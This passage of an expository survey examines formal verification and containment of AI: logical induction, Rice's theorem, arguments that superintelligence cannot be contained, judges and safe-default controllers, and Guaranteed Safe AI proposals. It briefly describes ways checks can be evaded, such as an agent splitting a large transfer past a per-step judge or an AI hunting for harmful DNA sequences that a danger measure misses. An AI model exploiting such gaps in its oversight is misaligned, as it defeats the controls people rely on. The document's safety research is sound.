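A known remedy, often called the chicken rule, has the agent first search for a proof that it will not take one of the bills. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that bill. When F is consistent, the agent never finds one, because F could then also prove that the agent takes the bill, which would make F inconsistent.

The rule also prevents the spurious proof. F can easily prove from the environment's code that if the agent takes $10, it gets $10. If F also proved that the agent gets $0 if it takes $10, the two results would imply that the agent does not take $10. As long as the first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second, the agent would have found a proof of this in the first search, which cannot happen if F is consistent. So the agent finds no proof that $5 is better, and takes $10.

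The rule that makes the agent's reasoning about its options sensible also makes the agent harder to prove safe, because F has no short proof of what the agent will do. Suppose the agent can also erase a file. The rule makes the agent erase the file if it ever proves that it won't. If F is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, so a designer who wants to prove that the agent will leave the file alone must use either a longer proof than the agent's search covers or a stronger system.

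For an agent that uses probabilities, the corresponding rule is to take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Such an agent actually takes the other action from time to time, so it learns what that action leads to. If it took the $5 bill in 1% of 1,000 rounds, it would lose about $50. The loss can be permanent if one of the options is a trap.

An agent that tries an action unpredictably may also learn the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a rare, random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But if the agent then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

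### Logical induction: probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that cannot get a proof may still estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with mathematical statements, because it requires anyone who is certain of a statement to be certain of everything that follows from it logically. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slow theorem prover produces proofs in the background.

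"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities of statements as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell at the current price. A trader is a strategy that chooses its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome that the theorems released so far allow. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

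Suppose the market priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every n. A trader could sell one share for each digit, waiting for the theorem prover to settle earlier bets so that its risk stays limited. It would have to pay $1 on about one share in ten, so it would make about 20 cents per share, or $200 after 1,000 digits, and it could go on forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move to about 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

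Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and sets prices that this trader cannot exploit.

The criterion ensures that the inductor often learns a pattern long before it can be proved. Suppose a fast procedure lists programs that all eventually stop. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program stopping then approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs take to run. The inductor likewise becomes confident that F has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows.

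A program could do that much by trusting every system until someone refuted it, but logical inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent systems without having to wait for a refutation. If a fast procedure lists inconsistent systems, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth system being consistent approaches zero as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

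The obvious proof in F that Searcher acts well at a given step is as long as the computation itself. But if F is consistent, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that Searcher acts well at step 2^n, without running it that far. An agent could use this estimate to choose Searcher over a mediocre policy for the next billion steps. If F proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency, however, the inductor's probability that Searcher will always act well settles strictly between 0 and 1.

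Logical inductors also have a form of the self-trust that F cannot have because of Löb's theorem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists strong trust in their own reasoning among the inductors' properties. Roughly, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 90%, an inductor already gives it a probability of about 90% or more. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the inductor is never certain that its later beliefs are true. But a logical inductor does not choose actions, so it is not yet an agent that can approve its successors.

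### Why logical induction sets no deadline

The guarantees apply only as the number of days goes to infinity. The prices could be nonsense for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. We therefore can't use the criterion to judge how far to trust the price on any given day.

No program can calculate the missing deadlines for every statement either, where a deadline is a day after which the price stays within 0.1 of its final value. The price of a theorem approaches 1 and the price of a refutable statement approaches 0, so the prices on those days would separate the theorems of F from the statements F refutes. But no program D can do this for every statement. Let S be the statement "D classifies S as refutable". If D classifies S as refutable, F can prove S by checking the computation, so D is wrong. If D classifies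 S as a theorem, F can refute S in the same way, so D is wrong again.

An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection had raised the same worry about *Inductive Coherence*, an earlier MIRI paper with similar aims. The reviewer suspected that no algorithm could decide how close a current estimate was to its final value, and noted that the running time was double-exponential. A double-exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ reaches a 309-digit number when n is 10. An internal reviewer would have preferred to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably with the computing time it has. This reviewer observed that a system could satisfy the paper's condition while being certain of something false, as long as more computation would correct the error.

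Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, does not select which questions to work on, and has "poor convergence bounds". They call it impractical and present it as a theory of good reasoning under limited deduction.

### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often believe a statement for reasons that fall short of proof but are more specific than a market price. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022), examines whether such reasoning could have its own rules. It starts from the idea that when people have no specific reason to expect two quantities to be related, they estimate the average of the product by multiplying the two averages. A later argument may change the estimate by showing that the quantities are related, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers.

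The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved it. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one case in (ln n)². Adding this up over all numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

The two events are related. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so the chance that both are odd is one half instead of one quarter, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is one third instead of four ninths, which multiplies the estimate by three quarters. Adjusting for every prime in this way multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32 and gives a prediction of about 8,250 pairs. The actual number is 8,169. Since the predicted total grows without limit as the range grows, mathematicians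 are confident that there are infinitely many pairs.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments like these and returns a best estimate. They list properties the estimator should have, for example that its estimates for different quantities be consistent with one another, and report that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the sensible uses of independence without also accepting spurious ones. The estimate also depends on which arguments are supplied. An estimator given only the correction for the number 2 would predict about 12,500 pairs of twin primes.

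The Alignment Research Center, where the work began, hopes to apply such estimates to neural networks, whose behaviour is usually too complicated for proofs. In 2025, Neyman published a conjecture that, if true, would give this hope some support. It concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a string of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output. The relevant property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

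If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send about 1,000 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that it sends none there is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that explains it. Checking all these inputs would prove the property, but their number quadruples each time n goes up by one, and there may be no shorter proof.

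Neyman conjectured, but did not prove, that every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must accept some explanation for every circuit with the property, but it may also wrongly accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, some facts about programs would have short explanations that a machine could check even though they have no short proofs, but accepting an explanation would not guarantee that the claim is true.

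## From 2021: Whether undecidability rules out verifying intelligent systems

Neyman's conjecture concerns facts about programs that may have no short proof. Several papers make the much broader claim that nobody can verify the safety of a sufficiently intelligent system. They rely mostly on undecidable problems, which are yes-or-no questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable.

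### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written. For example, "never outputs a forbidden command" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

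To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever outputs the forbidden command. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I, hiding any output, and then outputs the command. The new program outputs the command exactly when T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. For other properties, the proof replaces the forbidden command with a program that differs from an endless loop in whether it has the property.

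Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always answers and is right about every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that the program "output 0 and stop" never outputs the forbidden command. A checker can approve this program, reject programs that plainly output the command, and answer "don't know" about the rest without ever making a mistake. The theorem implies only that such a checker must answer "don't know" about some programs.

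It also follows that some safe programs have no proof of safety. If a program ever issues a forbidden command, running it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually reveal this. Suppose a formal system F proved every safe program safe and never proved a falsehood. One could then run any program while searching F's proofs, until either the run revealed a forbidden command or the search found a proof of safety. This would decide the safety of every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. F must therefore fail to prove some safe programs safe, as it did with Searcher, but the argument does not show that these include any program people want to use.

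### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than humans. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, a control strategy must stop the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and let it act otherwise.

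Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running R on D will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which runs any program T on any input I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. A function that judged every program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function exists. The proof is sound and is essentially the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm as the property.

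The next step is weaker, because people would want to contain a particular machine, not every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and that its language includes an instruction that harms humans. But a system that can simulate any program may still be easy to prove harmless. For example, a program could run whatever code it receives, discard the result and output 0. Nobody can predict in general whether it will finish, but it can only output 0.

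*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The same distinction applies here, because a particular safety property may have a simple proof even if some of the system's behaviour is undecidable.

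The definition of containment is also demanding because the controller must let every harmless program act. If it were allowed to block some harmless programs, it could run R in isolation for a million steps and block it unless it finished with an output known to be safe. A controller could also intercept harmful actions as they arise. For example, it could block HaltHarm's call to its harmful routine without having to predict whether the program would reach that call. The controller would need to recognise a harmful action before it takes effect, which may be very hard, but for reasons other than the halting problem.

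Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They dismiss this approach for superintelligence, which they expect to use a language that can express any computation and to take the state of the world as input. They think problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require machines of this kind. But a language that can express any computation can also express programs that are easy to verify, such as "output 0 and stop", so using one does not rule out verification. The complexity of the world is a better reason to expect difficulty, but they do not prove that every useful system falls outside the verifiable classes.

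One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows that people can sometimes settle some cases of an undecidable problem. The busy beaver problem is to find how much a Turing machine with n states can do before it halts, and no algorithm solves it for every n. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. The 2025 paper on the fifth busy beaver value has since settled the five-state case, showing that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps.

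### Who checks the checker

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) gives another reason to doubt that anyone can verify an AI system. The peer-reviewed journal *Physica Scripta* published a version of the paper in 2017. Yampolskiy defines a verifier as a person or program that checks every step of a proof. A verifier can make mistakes, so it needs another verifier to check it, and so on without end. He concludes that confidence in a proof can keep rising but never reach 100%.

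Mistakes by checkers are a real problem. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of software code. But his argument is informal, and it applies equally to a program that only outputs 0 and stops and to a superintelligence. It also leaves room for very high confidence. If three checkers each miss an error 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a million. A mistake they share, such as a wrong definition of safety, could make the risk far higher.

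Yampolskiy accepts that probabilistic checking could provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. He also applies the argument to itself, saying it is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey published in the peer-reviewed *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023, instead derives both unverifiability and uncontainability from Rice's theorem. This argument is separate from the one about an endless chain of checkers. Rice's theorem would hold even if every checker were infallible, whereas the chain argument concerns mistakes that checkers could make even if every safe program had a proof.

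Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish limits on deduction, such as Rice's theorem, from intractability, where a solution exists but takes too much time or memory. They also examine Yampolskiy's proof that humans cannot fully control a superior intelligence. They observe that the proof would also show that nobody can fully control another human, or even themselves, and they call for a better definition of control.

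### A program that its trusted verifier cannot approve

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan thank anonymous reviewers in their preprint but name no journal or conference.

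Suppose the system, A, always answers and never acts at random. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that works as follows:

1. Ask A whether G halts.
2. If A says that it does, loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A said that G halts, G would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never says that G halts, so G halts. People who trust A can conclude from this short proof that G halts, but A cannot give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that act at random and, under some conditions, to other questions, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

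The theorem follows from their definitions, but the comparison with humans is uneven because the human proof assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, people can prove only that G halts if A is accurate, and an AI system could prove that too. If the assumption is wrong, people's conclusion about G may also be wrong. As with Löb's theorem, the difficulty arises when a system relies on the correctness of its own conclusions.

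A second system could approve G, but that system would fail on another program. Humans face the same limit. Suppose a program loops forever if a mathematician called Alice says that it halts. Alice cannot correctly say that it halts, but an AI system that assumes she is accurate can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general. They acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

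The version with a time limit is more relevant to real computers. Whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps is always decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and see. Suppose program H runs A to predict whether H will still be running after 1,000 steps. If A outputs "yes", H stops, and otherwise H loops forever. Suppose also that H takes 10 steps beyond those A uses. If A output "yes" after 900 steps, H would stop after 910 and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore take about 990 steps to output "yes", or output "don't know".

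People who trust A can prove in a few lines that H will still be running, and the proof stays just as short if the limit is 10³⁰ steps. A would need about 30,000 years to safely give the same answer on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. In this version, the answer is computable but may take too long to reach.

### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but draw a different conclusion. They think developers should start with parts already proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve what was proved, rather than build an arbitrary system and then try to verify it. They assume that someone has written a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if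 the output is acceptable.

A simple neural network does a fixed amount of computation in each layer, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. If its input has L bits, one can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and judge every output. With 80 bits, a computer that tested 10¹⁸ inputs per second would finish in about two weeks. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, and the number of possible images has almost 1,900 digits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be intractable.

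They therefore suggest running the judge alongside the network and replacing any output the judge rejects with a default output that it accepts. Every output is then acceptable, and the only thing anyone has to prove about the network is that it halts. The judge must also halt, and the designer must supply an acceptable default for every input.

Loops can break the halting guarantee. A language model may never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers limit the number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state, or a utility function whose penalty for elapsed time eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent halts, but the utility function only makes halting the better choice, so an agent that plans badly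 might continue.

Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this also requires a limit on the inputs. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and outputs a forbidden command if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if T never halts. A method that could decide whether any program of this kind is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. Their exhaustive check avoids this difficulty because the network's inputs have a fixed length.

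A judge that examines outputs one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. If it approves any bank transfer of up to $100, an agent can move $100,000 in 1,000 transfers. If the judge is also given a running total and rejects any transfer that would take it above $100, a short proof shows that the agent never transfers more than $100 in total, whatever model it uses. The proof has to cover the whole loop rather than each step separately.

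### Finite machines and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita replies directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He agrees that one can decide whether a fixed finite system is safe. But a system that modifies itself may take many forms, and he argues that a lasting guarantee must hold for every possible finite configuration.

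He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. First-order logic can express claims such as "every object has a larger one". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer's memory over a limited period.

Like Rice's theorem, this result does not rule out proofs in particular cases. For example, every finite, nonempty set of whole numbers has a largest member, as a short induction proves. The proof about the $100 limit likewise works for any amount of memory that can hold the running total. If the designer also limits the memory, only finitely many configurations are possible, and the question becomes decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita is right that exhaustively checking one version proves nothing about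 the next, but a single proof can cover every version the design allows.

He also points out that checking even one finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Researchers generally believe, but nobody has proved, that no fast algorithm can solve all such problems. If they are right, no verifier can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and fast in all cases. A practical verifier can give up completeness and return "don't know" when a case is too hard.

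Chess shows that a decidable problem can be infeasible to solve. Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of positions at around 10⁴⁴, so an exhaustive search could in principle find the best move in each one. Just visiting them all would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years at 10¹⁸ positions per second. A program that checks each move against the rules before playing it can still be proved, without such a search, never to make an illegal move.

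Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version. He assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. Under these assumptions, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because preserving that status is a nontrivial semantic property.

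He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. This does not follow. Suppose a system answers every question with a number and is safe if every answer is positive. Each modification adds 1 to its answers, except that an answer of 5 becomes 0. This rule makes the safe program "always answer 5" unsafe, so the theorem applies. But a system that starts by always answering 10 will later answer 11, then 12, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet induction proves that it will always be safe.

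More useful systems can have lasting guarantees for similar reasons. For example, an agent could keep rewriting the model that proposes transfers while a separate program that the agent cannot change enforces the $100 limit. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if the designer allows only a fixed set of modifications, though he says this reduces the agent's capacity for self-improvement.

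He also argues that using one AI system to supervise another does not solve the problem. He thinks a weaker supervisor will miss some violations, while one powerful enough to catch them all will be just as hard to verify. His argument about weaker supervisors works well against testing. A system can behave correctly on every input from 0 to t and fail on t + 1. If it extends its good behaviour each time the testers add another input, it will pass every test and still be unsafe.

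But a verifier that reads code can also cover inputs it has not tried. For example, a one-line proof can show what the program "output 0 and stop" does on every input. His argument about powerful supervisors assumes that they modify themselves under a rule that can make a safe system unsafe, so it does not apply to a supervisor that uses a fixed proof checker or a fixed limit on actions.

### How much capability a provable design gives up

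Considering only provable designs avoids undecidability, but it may exclude useful systems. Requiring a system to halt sacrifices little usefulness when its task has a deadline. A counter can stop the program after the number of steps the deadline allows. This cuts off only runs that would have missed the deadline anyway, and the counting slows the other runs only slightly.

Requiring every action to pass a judge can reduce performance much more. Suppose a task takes ten good actions in a row, and the judge wrongly rejects each one 20% of the time, independently. An agent that would otherwise always succeed then completes about 11% of its tasks. If the judge wrongly rejects only 1% of good actions, the agent completes about 90%. The loss depends on how precisely harmful actions can be separated from harmless ones, which the undecidability theorems do not measure.

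There is little evidence on how much capability advanced systems would lose by being made verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues assert that verifiable programs are too limited for society's hardest problems, but they do not test this. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that default outputs may make a system less accurate, but they report no experiments. Legg's theorem does not answer the question either, because it concerns proving that predictors are powerful rather than that they are safe.

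How hard a proof is also depends on the property being proved. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. If the network's last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1, a one-line proof shows that the output stays in that range for every possible image. To prove that the network recognises cats correctly, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a cat.

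## From 2023: Proposals to require proofs for AI systems

Since 2023, several AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should not run, or should not act, without a proof of safety. The proof would have to show only that a system avoids specified harms, not that it does its job well.

### Computers that run only proved programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose computers that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. George Necula introduced such programs, known as proof-carrying code, in 1998. Other dangerous equipment would check proofs too. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each stop unless it received a proof of safety.

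Society would agree on the safety standards, as it does for new medicines, and the hardware would enforce them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, should be illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds.

An untrusted AI could write both a program and its proof, because a proof is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a program of only 300 lines that can check any proof in ZFC set theory. People would still need to be able to rely on the checker and the specification.

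Finding the proof may still take too long. Searching every possible 100-bit proof, as AIXItl does, means trying about 10³⁰ strings. If the proof splits into two 50-bit halves, searching for each separately means trying only about 2 × 10¹⁵. This works only if someone can guess the intermediate result that joins the halves. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at guessing such results, partly because programmers already divide large programs into pieces that they can reason about separately.

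In their plan, a large neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would extract its method and rewrite it as ordinary code. They expect to verify this code rather than the network itself. In his talk, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned it into Python code, and his team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition also has a short, exact definition, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

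### Must a safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs are the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They infer from this theorem, and from computers having finitely many states, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

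But the lack of a proof means only that the property fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms, and that structure may not be the real machine. For example, Searcher, the policy that looks for a contradiction in a formal system F, always acts well if F is consistent, even though F cannot prove that it does.

The inference does hold for a completely described computer with a fixed amount of memory, but the proof may be an exhaustive check that nobody could finish. If the axioms describe the computer's surroundings only in part, a proof may also be missing because they leave out the fact that keeps the system safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's better argument is that, without a proof, people would have to rely on evidence that an adversary could manipulate.

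### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed a more flexible version of the proposal. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell, who had worked on bounded-optimal agents in the 1990s. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three parts:

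- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof or another quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three examples for each.

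| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Level 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Level 2: instructions in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Level 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Level 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
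| Verifier | Level 2: a standard set of tests | Level 8: a search that would eventually cover every case, with a known bound on what remains | Level 10: a proof or sound probability bound that people can read and check |

One system can combine several levels. For example, a self-driving car could have a very reliable model of its own sensors and a weaker model of how pedestrians behave.

If the verifier cannot prove that a violation is impossible, it may still be able to prove that the probability of one is below some limit. If even that is too hard, Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimate of the limit that becomes correct as computing time grows. Like logical induction, such an estimate may be off by an unknown amount at any given time. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

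They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a backup controller should take over and bring the system to a safe state. Switching the system off may be dangerous, for example in a moving car. The operator can also approve the system for only a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop.

### A controller with a safe default

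A water tank is a simple example of how these parts work together. Every minute, an AI controller chooses how many litres to pump into the tank, aiming to pump when electricity is cheap. The specification requires the tank to always contain between 20 and 100 litres. In the world model, customers use between 0 and 6 litres a minute, and only pumping and customer use affect the level.

If the tank contains x litres and the controller chooses to add u, the next level will be between x + u − 6 and x + u. A checker allows the action only if both are between 20 and 100. Otherwise, a default rule replaces the action, adding 6 litres if the tank contains less than 60 and nothing if it contains 60 or more.

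If the level starts between 20 and 100, it stays there:

1. If the checker allows the action, the next level is in the permitted range by definition.
2. If the default rule adds 6 litres, the level cannot fall, and it stays below 66.
3. If the default rule adds nothing, the level cannot rise, and it stays at 54 or above.

The same reasoning applies every minute, so the tank never overflows or runs too low.

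Like the proof about the $100 limit on bank transfers, this one requires no assumptions about the AI that proposes the actions. If the controller always chose to add 1,000 litres, the default rule would run the tank forever, keeping the water level safe, though the electricity might be expensive.

Proving that the controller saves money would require assumptions about future prices and demand, as well as an analysis of the controller. Safety is easier to prove here because a simple rule already achieves it, and each check only has to cover the next minute.

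The checker can also block harmless actions. If the tank contains 98 litres, the checker won't let the controller add 5, because the model allows for customers using no water. If customers in fact always use at least 3 litres a minute, adding 5 would be safe.

### When the model or the specification is wrong

Suppose the tank has no lid, and heavy rain can add 3 litres a minute. With 98 litres in the tank, the checker lets the controller add 2. If nobody uses any water, the rain can bring the total to 103 litres, and the tank overflows. This can happen even though the proof was valid, because its world model left out the rain.

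The designer could add rain to the model, but then the default rule would no longer be safe. If the tank starts at 60 litres and the controller adds nothing, rain could raise the level to 99 litres after 13 minutes and past 100 in the next minute. Pumping less cannot prevent this, so the designer must fit a lid or a drain, or accept a guarantee that lasts 13 minutes. A model that allows for more hazards can therefore make permanent safety impossible to prove.

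Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for possible errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε equal to one in a million and one step per minute, this gives 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. The true probability of safety may be higher, since not every error causes harm. But ε has to come from evidence about the world, and for a new environment the value may be little more than a guess.

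The specification can also miss the harm that people care about. The tank's specification covers the amount of water but not whether the water is safe to drink. For a DNA synthesiser, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that it cannot make certain pathogens, and they consider such a proof achievable soon. If the specification were a list of forbidden sequences, the proof could be short. But a sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ by one letter, and a list containing only the original would allow them all. To decide which variants to ban, someone would have to know which are dangerous.

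They also suggest a much more ambitious system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a limit. The system would need a model of how molecules cause disease. A simpler measure of danger might work for ordinary orders but fail against an AI that searches for harmful sequences that the measure rates as low-risk.

Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody has mathematically defined which images show a pedestrian, but a collision can be defined in a world model that includes people's positions. A safety proof for a self-driving car must then assume something about how often the car fails to recognise people, and that the hardware works as described. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

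### Critics and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* attributes the two most substantial critiques to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. In his view, researchers could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. The most serious threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, and he thought scientists were far from having good enough models of these, or enough data to use such models. He also doubted that AI would solve these problems before the threats arrived.

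In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biological models would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He also thinks a plan to build only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

Dickson described the proposals as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on a 0% failure rate, because a specification can allow some probability of harm. That is true of the 2024 proposal, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal better. They say that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably never do so.

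Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

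This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model of the world.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of ways in which each person might behave and verifying that the system is safe for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a set when the AI is capable of exploiting people's psychology. For the water tank, the equivalent set was easy to describe as the range from 0 to 6 litres. For a chatbot, a set that included every possible reaction would include someone doing something terrible after reading a harmless sentence, so the verifier could not approve any reply. A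 narrower set might leave out the way a real person would react. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only where they could formally verify the results.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024. Dalrymple led it at first. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

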